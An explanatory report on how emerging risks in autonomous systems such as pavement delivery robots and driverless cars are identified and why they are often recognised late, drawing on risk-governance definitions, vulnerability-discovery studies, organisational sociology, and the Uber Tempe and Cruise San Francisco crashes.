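# Identifying emerging risks in new autonomous technology, and why they are often recognised late

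## What counts as an emerging risk, and as late recognition

An emerging risk is one that is new, or familiar but arising in new conditions, and whose causes, likelihood or consequences are still poorly understood. Risk managers apply the term to subjects as different as synthetic biology and ageing infrastructure. It suits new autonomous technology well because driverless cars, delivery robots, drones, humanoid robots and software agents all act in surroundings that their developers cannot fully describe in advance, and nobody has decades of accident records for them. Developers and the public often learn of a flaw in such a system only after a crash, an attack or a published incident. Whether that counts as late recognition depends on who could have known about the flaw earlier and what they could have known.

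### The machine and its operating conditions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions in a changing environment without a person approving each one. Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, use a looser definition that covers any machine or software that performs a task on its own once someone has switched it on. That would include a washing machine. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and they reproduce a six-level scale from the US Office of Naval Research that runs from human-operated to fully autonomous. A robot that phones a person when it gets stuck would be below the top level.

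Most of the illustrations use the example fleet, an invented service whose figures are all made up. It has 200 pavement delivery robots in one city, each with cameras, satellite positioning and a mobile data link. A cloud service controls the fleet, the developer sends software updates over the air, and five remote assistants answer the robots' requests for help. When all five are on shift, each covers 40 robots.

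A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the places, weather, speeds and situations its developer designed it for. They now matter in law as well. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026. According to a law firm's briefing on the draft, Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer would have to describe geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. For the example fleet, the conditions might be pavements in the inner districts that are dry or wet but free of snow, a maximum speed of 6 km/h, daylight or street lighting,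 and the presence of pedestrians and cyclists.

Such a list cannot cover everything a robot will eventually meet in a city, such as a street market or a temporary ramp over a trench. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) conclude that requirements and tests for road traffic are necessarily incomplete because the environment is open and the vehicles are complex. Some risk therefore remains that engineers can treat but never eliminate.

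### Hazard, vulnerability and risk

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of slides on a method for analysing hazards in a design, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. For example, a robot that keeps rolling while low sun blinds its cameras is in a hazardous state. If a pedestrian steps out of a doorway in front of it, they collide. On most sunny evenings no one steps out, so the hazard is present but causes no accident.

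Risk analysts use "hazard" more broadly. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines it as any source of risk whose possible consequences relate to harm, including explosives and pathogens. The narrower sense is more useful for a machine that moves and makes decisions, because a designer can rule out a state of the robot but not the presence of pedestrians.

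A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a maintenance password shared by all 200 robots. Aven and colleagues again define the term more broadly in the glossary, as the degree to which any source of risk, hostile or not, affects a system.

Risk has no single agreed definition. Braun and colleagues quote the definition that underlies many safety standards, which is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The glossary gives seven definitions in words and treats numerical formulas as descriptions of risk rather than as risk itself. One description is a list of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, cᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and cᵢ its consequence. Another is (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the specified consequences, Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them, usually a probability, and K is the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of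 how strong that knowledge is.

K is especially important for new technology. Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a robot injures someone at a given crossing this year at one in a thousand. The first has logs of several million crossings, and the second has a hunch and a week of trials. Their triplets are identical, and only K records that the second figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. An emerging risk is one for which K is weak, as it is for the second analyst.

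### One robot, three kinds of problem

A robot from the fleet might run into a woman in dark clothing at a pedestrian crossing because its cameras fail to pick her out. This would be a safety problem, which means harm from a failure, a design limit or ordinary misuse. It could happen even if nothing had broken, because cameras that work as specified may still be too weak for the light at the crossing.

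Someone could also obtain the maintenance password and steer the robot into the road. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to make the system do what it should not, and it requires the engineer to reason differently. The engineer can use logs to estimate how often people in dark clothing use the crossing, but logs are a poor guide to what an attacker will do, because the attacker picks the time and place.

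In the last case, the mobile data link fails while the robot is halfway across. The robot cannot reach a remote assistant, so it stops and blocks the way. Resilience is the ability to keep an acceptable level of service during a disturbance and to recover after it. A resilient robot would finish the crossing and park at the kerb, and a resilient fleet would resume deliveries soon after the link returned. Aven and colleagues' definition includes recovery from events that are "even unknown". This makes resilience attractive for new systems because an engineer can give the robot a safe way to stop without having listed every cause of a lost link.

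These categories of risk overlap. A hijacked robot can injure a pedestrian just as a badly designed one can, so Braun and colleagues consider it mandatory for safety engineering to cover malicious action. A robot stranded on a crossing may force a wheelchair user into traffic.

In this vocabulary, something can be safe and still cause some harm. Braun and colleagues cite the general standard, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and the automotive standards, which use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk". They also repeat Koopman and Widen's warning about managing risk only in total. The example fleet might injure fewer people per delivery than bicycle couriers do, yet repeatedly fail to give way to people with walking frames. New risks like this can go unnoticed when only the average is checked.

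### Competing definitions of emerging risk

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) wrote its definition of emerging risk for practising managers. Its *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) covers both new risks and familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. The guidelines sort these risks by origin. Some come from a lack of knowledge about a new product. For example, no one yet knows how guide dogs react to 200 robots. Others come from growing complexity and the connections between systems. The rest arise when the context around an established technology changes, as when a city opens its pavements to electric scooters.

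IRGC points out that familiarity depends on who manages the risk, which matters for late recognition because the same risk can be routine for one organisation and unfamiliar to another. Uncertainty may reflect a real gap in knowledge or a failure to apply knowledge that already exists. A robot maker that has never run machines in frost may be facing a risk that every operator of street-cleaning vehicles understands.

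Flage and Aven (2015), in *Emerging risk*, define the concept more strictly. They say an activity carries emerging risk when background knowledge is weak but contains indications, or justified beliefs, that a type of event new to that activity could occur and have severe consequences. They class emerging risks as known unknowns. Their term "black swan" covers events that no one suspects, events that some people know about but the people assessing the risk do not, and some events that are already known. Under this definition, there is only ignorance and not yet an emerging risk until some indication exists, so it would be unfair to call anyone late before then. Flage and Aven also recognise that knowledge develops, so a black swan can become an emerging risk when someone notices a sign of it.

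The two accounts differ on how to treat knowledge that others have but the analysts lack. Suppose security researchers know of a flaw in a radio module and the robot maker does not. Under Flage and Aven's scheme, this looks like a black swan for the maker's analysts. Under IRGC's wording, it is an emerging risk, because the knowledge was available and the maker had not applied it. IRGC's treatment seems better for a study of late recognition, because otherwise a company that failed to read existing research would not count as late.

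*Risk management* (2023), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known by its number, 31050, considers emerging risks from the point of view of the organisation facing them. It describes these risks by their newness, insufficient data and a lack of verifiable information, but its list of terms does not define them. It also names forms they can take: risks the organisation has not recognised or experienced before, familiar risks in a context where existing knowledge does not apply, risks that are evolving significantly, systemic risks, and novel combinations of risks. The last two are useful additions because they cover problems that arise when risks interact. For example, poor camera performance in rain and a slow data link may each be well understood, while nobody has considered that on a wet evening the robots will send far more requests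 for help over that link. This breadth also makes the description vague, and ISO concedes that the characteristics it lists need not all apply to every emerging risk and are not unique to emerging risks.

Mazri (2017), in *(Re) Defining Emerging Risks*, reviews a large set of definitions and objects that no feature in them separates emerging risks from other risks, and that "emerging" names an early stage every risk goes through. This seems largely right, and IRGC partly agrees, since it describes a continuum along which emerging risks gradually become familiar. Late recognition can still be studied if emergence is a stage, because one can ask when that stage began and how long it lasted.

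### Emerging and emergent

"Emergent" and "emerging" have different meanings. Emergent behaviour arises from interactions between the parts of a system, and no part shows it alone. Kaloudi and Li give the example of London's Millennium Footbridge, which closed after walking crowds produced sideways forces that its designers had not anticipated. Traffic jams are another example, because studying one driver and one car does not explain them. They also describe a hypothetical swarm of drones in which false sensor data leads to a wrong estimate of the swarm's state, and then to wrong control commands.

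Emergent behaviour and emerging risk overlap, but they are not the same. Suppose a burst water main closes a street and all 200 robots in the example fleet pick the same alley as a detour. The jam is emergent, and the first time it happens the risk is emerging too. After two years of such jams, with a routing rule that spreads the robots out, the behaviour is still emergent but the risk is familiar. Low sun that blinds a single robot's cameras may be an emerging risk in a new city, even though it involves no interaction between robots. Published usage adds to the confusion. Kaloudi and Li call the harm that comes from interactions "emergent risk" and equate it with black swans, which Flage and Aven distinguish from emerging risk.

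### Four dates and the recognition delay

Four dates give the outline of any flaw's history. The table sets them out with an invented case from the example fleet.

| Date | What marks it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Design date | The flaw enters the design | 1 March 2024: an update makes the cameras slow to detect people with walking frames |
| Warning date | A first warning is available from which someone could have identified the risk | 10 September 2024: a remote assistant notes that a robot stopped centimetres from a man with a walking frame |
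| Action date | The developer first acts on the risk | 8 April 2025: the developer bars the robots from streets near care homes and starts work on a correction |
| Public date | People outside the company can learn of the flaw | 20 June 2025: a local newspaper describes it |

This report uses "recognition delay", which is not a standard term, to mean the time from the warning date to the action date. In the invented case, it was 210 days. The flaw had been in service for 193 days before the warning date, and the newspaper story appeared 73 days after the action. It helps to keep these intervals separate because they need different remedies. Better analysis and testing before release might have shortened the 193 days, while better handling of the assistants' notes would have shortened the 210.

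In the final draft of its specification, ISO (2023) included similar intervals among its time indicators: the time from a change in circumstances to the first weak signals, the time from such a change to the identification of a risk, and the time from identification to the event. None of these ends when the organisation acts, which seems to leave out an important interval, the one between identifying a risk and responding to it. OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, which draws on case studies of Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States, found that governments consistently had difficulty acting on the risks they identified, and one American official blamed a lack of incentives to take responsibility. Governments differ from robot companies, but if a company ignores an engineer's memo about a flaw, pedestrians are no safer than if nobody had noticed the flaw, and a measure of delay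 that ended with the memo would still count the company as prompt.

Company records can often settle the action date, and the public date is usually easy to find, but the warning date is a matter of judgement. The assistant's note of 10 September describes a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Its meaning is obvious to anyone who knows what happened later. In September, though, it was one of perhaps 3,000 notes (an invented figure), and a reasonable engineer could have put it down to a dirty lens. Suppose that a fourth note of the same kind arrived on 14 January 2025. An investigator who thinks that only the repeated pattern amounted to a warning will count from that date and get a delay of 84 days instead of 210. The records cannot settle which date is right. ISO describes weak signals as "subject to interpretation and bias", and here hindsight biases investigators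 towards the earlier date and the longer delay.

The measured delay also depends on who had the warning. It may have been in the developer's own logs, a rival's recall notice or an academic paper about the same type of camera. If the paper is older than the robot, a delay measured from its publication includes months when the developer had no product to change. An honest account lists the possible dates and who could have seen each warning, and gives the delay as a range where the dates differ. A long delay does not prove carelessness, since limited data or unclear responsibility can also cause one.

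When outsiders find a flaw, or a crash reveals it, the public date may come before the developer's first action, and publication may cause that action. Some flaws have no public date because the developer notices and repairs them quietly. These are presumably among the flaws recognised fastest, so an average delay calculated only from published cases would probably make developers look slower than they are.

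## Why the risks of new autonomous systems are recognised late

In the invented case of the walking frames, the first warning came after 193 days, and the developer took another 210 days to act. Missing information and slow attackers mostly lengthen the first period. Incentives, habits and divisions between departments mostly lengthen the second, the recognition delay, although they also affect how hard people look for risks before the first warning.

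### Information that arrives only with use

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not know which changes it will need. By the time wide use reveals the harm, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

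The example fleet illustrates the dilemma (all figures are invented). Suppose the developer wants evidence that its robots seriously injure someone less than once per million kilometres. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the developer needs roughly three million kilometres without an injury to be 95% confident. A pilot of ten robots, each covering 15 km a day, would take about 55 years to cover that distance. The full fleet of 200 would take 1,000 days. The developer would therefore get most of the evidence that could justify the full release only after releasing all 200 robots.

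Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that participants at a 2022 workshop considered accident histories too short for a fair comparison with human-operated systems, and that data from similar systems sometimes exist but often go unused. The nuclear industry, for example, has long experience with people monitoring machines from a control room, much as the fleet's five remote assistants do.

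Over-the-air updates also weaken the second half of the dilemma. The developer can rewrite a braking rule overnight, but it cannot quickly add a heat-sensing camera to 200 robots or leave a contract with its only mobile network. Collingridge recommended taking small steps that are easy to reverse while people are still learning. An assessor can apply this idea by asking, for each assumption behind a safety claim, how many robots must be on the street before anyone could find out that the assumption is wrong. If it would take most of the fleet, and the assumption concerns a part that is hard to replace, the risk is likely to be recognised late.

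### Attackers need time to learn a system

Security flaws are also found late because an attacker has to study a system before finding a way in. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured this delay for 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs. They collected more than 30,000 vulnerabilities published between January 1999 and January 2008, each with a demonstrated practical exploit, and dated each by its earliest public report. For every release, they compared the time to the first vulnerability with the time from the first to the second.

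Engineers who model software reliability expect the wait for the first error to be shorter than the wait for the next, because the easy errors surface early and the rest take longer to find. Clark and colleagues found the opposite in 431 releases, 62% of those they studied. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days, with a range of one day to more than three years. They call this quiet period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software.

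| Measure | All releases | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to the first vulnerability | 110 | 115 | 98 |
| Median ratio of the first interval to the second | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| First vulnerabilities that also affected an earlier version | 77% | 83% | 59% |
| Median days once flaws already public at release are counted | 83 | 89 | 60 |

If vulnerabilities turned up at random at a constant rate, the first interval would be the longer one in 50% of releases, rather than the 62% observed. The result is therefore good evidence against the expected early rush of discoveries, but the effect is moderate, and the yearly figures vary from 49% to 71%. The 700 releases are also not independent tests, because versions of the same program share code and often share flaws. The overall ratio of 1.54 is higher than the ratio in either group, which is puzzling because the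 two groups make up nearly the whole sample. The direction of the effect therefore seems more trustworthy than its exact size.

Reused code shortens the time between a software release and the discovery of its first vulnerability. Of the first vulnerabilities, 77% also affected an earlier version, so they had gone unnoticed in at least one previous release and were not easy to find. The ratio of the time before the first vulnerability to the time between the first and second was almost twice as high when the first was in new code as when it was in old code. Vendors also shipped some releases with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues included these, the median ratio fell to 1.0, so the "honeymoon", the longer wait before the first vulnerability, had disappeared.

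A follow-up study, *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014), tested the explanation on the Firefox browser, which Mozilla published in two editions. The fast edition gained new features every six weeks, with an average of 290,000 added lines of code per version, while the slow edition received almost nothing but security repairs. Over the same period, the study counted 465 vulnerabilities that affected the fast edition, 420 of which also affected the slow one, so most were in old, shared code. *Blood in the Water* (Clark, Blaze and Smith) suggests that honeymoons also occur outside ordinary software. Researchers published one attack on a well-known family of security protocols in 1995, after a long quiet period, and then four in each of the next two years. This evidence is weaker, because the number of papers also depends on how many researchers are interested in the subject.

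The 110 days should not be used as a forecast for robots. Anyone could install the packages in the 2010 study at home and examine them at leisure. A pavement robot is expensive, belongs to its operator and depends on a cloud service that outsiders cannot inspect, so the parts unique to it may stay unexamined for longer. But its operating system and radio module probably contain code that attackers have known for years. The study also records the dates of public reports, not break-ins, so it misses attackers who keep a flaw to themselves. A fleet of 200 robots may also be too small to interest anyone yet.

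Frequent new code also has a safety drawback that the Firefox figures do not reflect. An update that makes attackers start learning again also makes some of the developer's own test results obsolete. Assessors should be wary when a developer offers a clean record since launch as proof of security. It is more useful to know how many hours skilled outsiders have spent attacking the robot and how old its reused components are.

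### Whether AI tools shorten the wait

Language models that read code quickly should shorten the learning time, and several discoveries suggest that they do. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) reports that AISLE, a security company, found 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including one that dates from 1998. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a one-hour AI scan that led to the discovery of a flaw affecting nearly every Linux distribution since 2017. Both searches found flaws in old, public code of the kind that robot makers reuse.

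Measurements of what happens after a flaw becomes public are harder to reconcile. *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports that the Zero Day Clock website puts the mean time from discovery to exploitation at nearly a year in 2021 and just over a day in 2026. The site counts only flaws known to have been exploited. This alone would make recent intervals look short, because a flaw published this summer can enter the 2026 figure only if attackers have already used it, while a flaw from 2021 has had five years to qualify.

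VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited flaws, found a smaller change. Its median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, reports no noticeable shortening. Among flaws that entered a list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their public record, the median wait was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. That measure excludes slow attacks by design, so it could miss a change that VulnCheck's median picks up. VulnCheck's median may have fallen partly because the average age of published flaws is falling. Google's count of monthly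 disclosures doubled between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

None of these figures covers the time from release to the first vulnerability, the interval that Clark and colleagues measured. This interval is probably shrinking for software that a model can read, and shrinking less for a robot whose code and hardware are hard to obtain. A developer can also run the same tools before release and get the first warning itself, in which case the delay shifts to the stage after the warning. Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos Preview model has found large numbers of flaws, says that the bottleneck is now people's capacity to triage, report and repair them. In a small example from The Decoder's article, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for nothing, and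 learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

### Who pays for a flaw

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that insecurity is caused at least as much by bad incentives as by bad technology. In many software markets, customers prefer the product that others already use, so companies gain more from an early lead than from a sound design and have reason to release first and fix problems later. Buyers also cannot easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they are unwilling to pay extra for security.

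Anderson's other main point was that people take care when they bear the losses from a failure. In his example of cash machines, a United States bank that disputed a customer's claim of fraud had to prove the customer wrong. British banks could usually make the customer prove the claim, so they became careless and suffered more fraud.

He also used simple arithmetic to show why defenders have the harder task. In a version with invented numbers, the fleet's software contains 10,000 flaws, each of which takes a tester a million hours to find on average. An attacker who tests for 100 hours can expect to find one flaw. The developer tests for 100,000 hours and finds about 950, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only about 10%. The developer would need to test for many times longer to be reasonably safe, and it is hard to show whoever approves the budget what each extra hour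 achieves.

Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about organisations in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*. Companies often reward employees for writing code and producing other local benefits, so employees have little reason to ask what could go wrong elsewhere. The people who build a technology are also often far removed from the people it affects, who may easily see the harm. Bliss and colleagues conclude that many harms are "willfully unforeseen", because a thorough analysis would have identified them but nobody carried one out. This qualifies Collingridge's argument, because a company can present a failure to look as an unavoidable lack of knowledge.

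Pavement robots fit Anderson's description closely. The people most exposed to them are pedestrians, who are not customers and have no contract with the operator. If a robot blocks a dropped kerb for ten minutes, a wheelchair user is held up and the operator may never hear of it. Incentives explain slow action on small, frequent harms like this better than slow action on rare, severe ones. A company can lose its permit and its investors after a fatal crash, so it has strong reasons to prevent one, provided that its managers believe it could happen. The evidence is also mostly reasoning and examples, with no measurements of how much delay incentives cause.

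An assessor can look for this problem in company documents by comparing when managers promised a launch with when the hazard analysis was due to finish. The assessor can also ask whether anyone has the authority to postpone the launch for safety reasons, whether that person has ever used it, and what happened to their career afterwards.

### How organisations get used to warnings

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied official reports on 84 accidents and disasters for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that a disaster usually follows an "incubation period", which can last for years. At the start, people's precautions and their beliefs about the dangers are adequate by the standards of the time. Events that conflict with those beliefs then accumulate, but nobody notices them or puts them together. Finally, an event occurs that no one can explain away, and the organisation revises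 its beliefs only afterwards.

Turner identified several reasons why people miss warning signs. An organisation may have a fixed idea of where danger comes from. It may dismiss complaints from outsiders because it assumes they know less. Different people may each hold part of the information, or a visible problem may draw attention away from a worse one. In 1966, a tip of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. Residents had complained about the tips, but the coal industry's thinking about safety focused on dangers underground.

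Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, examined a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber seals closed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and accepted the risk. Each safe return then made the next case of damage easier to accept, a pattern Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The seals failed on a cold morning in January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Most of the people involved had followed the rules, and they had come to treat the damage as normal through the official reviews.

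A milder version is common in software development. Clark and colleagues quote the makers of a code-checking tool, who report that when it found more than a thousand errors, developers most often recorded them as a baseline, left them alone and repaired only new ones. This is partly caution, because changing old code can break something that works. But a list of known flaws can then become a list of accepted ones without anyone having assessed them individually.

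In the example fleet, the same thing could happen to an alarm. Suppose the robots raised an alert whenever they stopped within 50 cm of a person. By June 2024 there are 40 alerts a day, none of which has involved an injury, so the engineers lower the limit to 30 cm. They may be right, since most of the alerts could come from curious people stepping towards a robot. But the change also removes the alerts that would have revealed the problem with walking frames. To tell a reasonable adjustment from a normalised deviation, an assessor can compare successive versions of each limit and look for the evidence recorded with each change. A limit deserves investigation if it has only ever been loosened, and only after the robots had broken it.

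Turner and Vaughan both started from disasters and worked backwards, and sociologists rarely study organisations that relax a limit without consequences. Their books therefore don't show that such processes usually end in disaster.

### Staff who work apart

An organisation can have all the information it needs to recognise a risk and still miss it. In the example fleet, a security engineer knows that a cheap jammer can block the mobile data link. A safety engineer knows that a robot stops when it loses the link, and regards stopping as safe. The operations staff know that robots on the morning route spend a lot of time on one busy level crossing. Each fact seems ordinary to the department that knows it. Only someone who knows all three will see that a person with a jammer could strand a robot on the railway.

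Thieme and colleagues report that participants in the 2022 workshop, 30 people from 20 organisations, concluded that risk specialists must join the design process early, "which is not always the case". They also thought that experts in computer science could not assess an autonomous system's effects without people who knew the setting in which it would operate. Participants in an earlier workshop in the series said that technical specialists are optimists by nature, which makes it harder for them to test their own machines critically.

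At the 2024 workshop, 30 participants from 23 organisations discussed what happens after autonomous systems are released. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about moving from design-focused safety work to continuous assessment in operation, including the analysis of near misses. Participants also warned that regulators may produce fragmented rules by reacting to prominent incidents. The proceedings of both workshops record the opinions of invited experts, many of whom study risk professionally and might be expected to want a larger role for risk specialists. The proceedings contain no estimates of how often these specialists become involved late or how much this delays the recognition of risks.

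Clark and colleagues cite a survey by Woody of developers who use agile methods, which deliver software in short, frequent cycles. The survey found that several standard security practices, including threat modelling, risk analysis and external review, were at least partly incompatible with rapid delivery. If a review takes longer than a release cycle, the reviewers may always be examining a version that the developer has already replaced. This would delay the recognition of risks even in a company that employed enough specialists and consulted them from the start.

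Research communities are also divided. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a workshop that brought two of them together, notes that participants in a workshop series on agents and robots tend not to be fully aware of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves correctly. Knowledge can also take years to pass from universities to companies. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies for accepting reports of flaws, academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and the first vendors to state that their policies covered such flaws, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. In a model extraction attack, an outsider copies a model by sending it many queries. Seven years is an upper limit on the delay in recognition, since either company may have acted internally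 long before it changed its public policy.

An assessor will learn more about whether departments cooperate from asking them about one event, such as a lost data link, than from reading an organisation chart. The safety, security and operations staff should each be asked separately what the robot does and what happens next. Contradictory answers suggest that nobody has analysed the event as a whole. The assessor can also check whether the first risk specialist joined the project before the developer ordered the sensors.

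### What the published record leaves out

All of this explains why risks might be recognised late. It is uncertain whether this usually happens, because the evidence comes mainly from flaws that became public and excludes those that developers fixed quietly.

Published cases can greatly overstate the average time a developer takes to act on warnings. Suppose a developer was warned of 100 flaws. It acted on 80 of them after 10 days each, and nobody outside heard of them. It acted on the other 20 after 200 days each, and these became public. The mean delay is (80 × 10 + 20 × 200) / 100, or 48 days, but someone working only from published cases would calculate 200 days.

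In software security, many of the flaws that AI finds may go unpublished. Help Net Security reports Google's observation that cloud providers often repair such flaws without requesting an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with its Mythos model, had produced more than 23,000 findings, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that VulnCheck could trace only 126 published entries to it, or about one for every 180 findings. This ratio shows how little of the work outsiders may see, but it does not measure how many risks were caught early, because some of the remaining findings may be duplicates, mistakes or flaws still awaiting repair.

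Published cases can also understate how long risks take to be recognised, because they leave out flaws that nobody has found yet and warnings that companies continue to ignore in private. Any study of discovery times completed before this year would have missed the OpenSSL flaw from 1998, even though it went undiscovered for longer than almost any flaw the study could have included. New products are especially affected, because any flaw found so far in a two-year-old robot was found within two years. Overall, published cases probably still overstate the typical delay, since quick, quiet repairs are presumably far more common than long concealments, but the records needed to confirm this are private.

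To correct for selection, researchers would need to start from systems rather than incidents. They could take every robot model released in a given year and obtain the developer's complete register of identified risks, including those removed before release, with the dates of the first warning and first action for each. If the developer had not acted on a warning by the end of the study, researchers would record the delay as at least the time since that warning, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients still alive when a trial ends. This method would miss flaws that nobody had warned about, but searching the same models again in later years would give some indication of how many there had been.

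Computer security already has a partial model for such records. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to vendors, publishes the date of each report and each release. *SoK* uses 1,417 of its advisories to calculate the median time from report to fix, which was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) instead measures the time between the day a vendor reserves a catalogue number for a flaw and the day the entry becomes public, which gives a minimum for the time between discovery and disclosure. Both measures include flaws that never led to an attack, which collections of incidents miss, but they leave out flaws that never receive an entry. Robot makers have no equivalent catalogue for safety problems.

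### Hindsight and the warning date

Even with better registers, people would still have to judge which early reports should count as warnings. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, showed in experiments published in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out consider that outcome more likely than people who do not. They also tend not to notice this influence, and believe they would have expected the outcome anyway. Accident investigators know the outcome too, so they can make the same mistake. Vaughan similarly argued that signals about the shuttle that looked obvious after the disaster had reached the engineers as mixed, weak or routine information.

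Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 notes from that time described a robot stopping unusually close to someone, and that all but the assistant's note of 10 September had harmless causes. Someone who picked one of the 60 at random in September would have had a one in 60 chance of finding the important note. An investigator who starts from the newspaper story and searches backwards for walking frames finds that note at once and never reads the others. To judge whether the developer should have acted, the investigator also needs to know about the other 59 and how long it would have taken to follow up all 60. If each check took ten minutes, the whole set would have taken ten hours, and the failure to check them would look much less excusable.

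Companies could preserve this information by having staff record, at the time, how serious they think each report is and why, in a form that nobody can edit later. Researchers could also test old warnings by giving all 60 notes, without the newspaper story, to experienced engineers who do not know the outcome, and asking which ones they would investigate. If the engineers pick the note about the walking frame far more often than the rest, it was a fair warning and the delay remains 210 days. If they pick it no more often than the others, there is a stronger case for counting from the fourth note in January, which gives a delay of 84 days.

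## How safety problems in driverless cars came to light

The public record of who noticed a problem, and when, is probably fuller for driverless cars than for any other new autonomous system. In the United States, a company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report with a dated chronology. An outsider can combine these reports with accident investigations, local news and complaints from people who encountered the cars on the street to work out most of the four dates, though the design date is usually the hardest to find.

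### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone, but the investigators also found serious faults in the software and in how Uber managed safety.

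The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's lane. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was likely, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving.

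Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the test cars, although in most of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test programme, emailed executives that cars were being damaged almost every other day and that operators needed better supervision. If his email counts as the warning, the recognition delay was six days, because Uber stopped testing on 19 March. But Miller wrote about collisions and operators in general, and nobody has published an earlier warning about the changing labels. The one-second pause was a deliberate choice, and Uber's engineers could have seen its danger without an incident on the road, by working through what would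 happen if someone crossed in the dark between junctions.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late to avoid hitting her, then stopped. It then dragged her about six metres underneath it while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

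Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to reconstruct the crash, found that the software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The software was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact of that kind, a reasonable response when nobody is under the car. It was also no longer tracking the woman, although one camera still showed her legs. The car made its final stop only when the software detected an abnormal wheel movement and classified it as a mechanical fault.

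Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only a few million miles, so road driving was unlikely to reveal the flaw any sooner. An analyst could still have found it by asking how the car would locate the other person after an impact.

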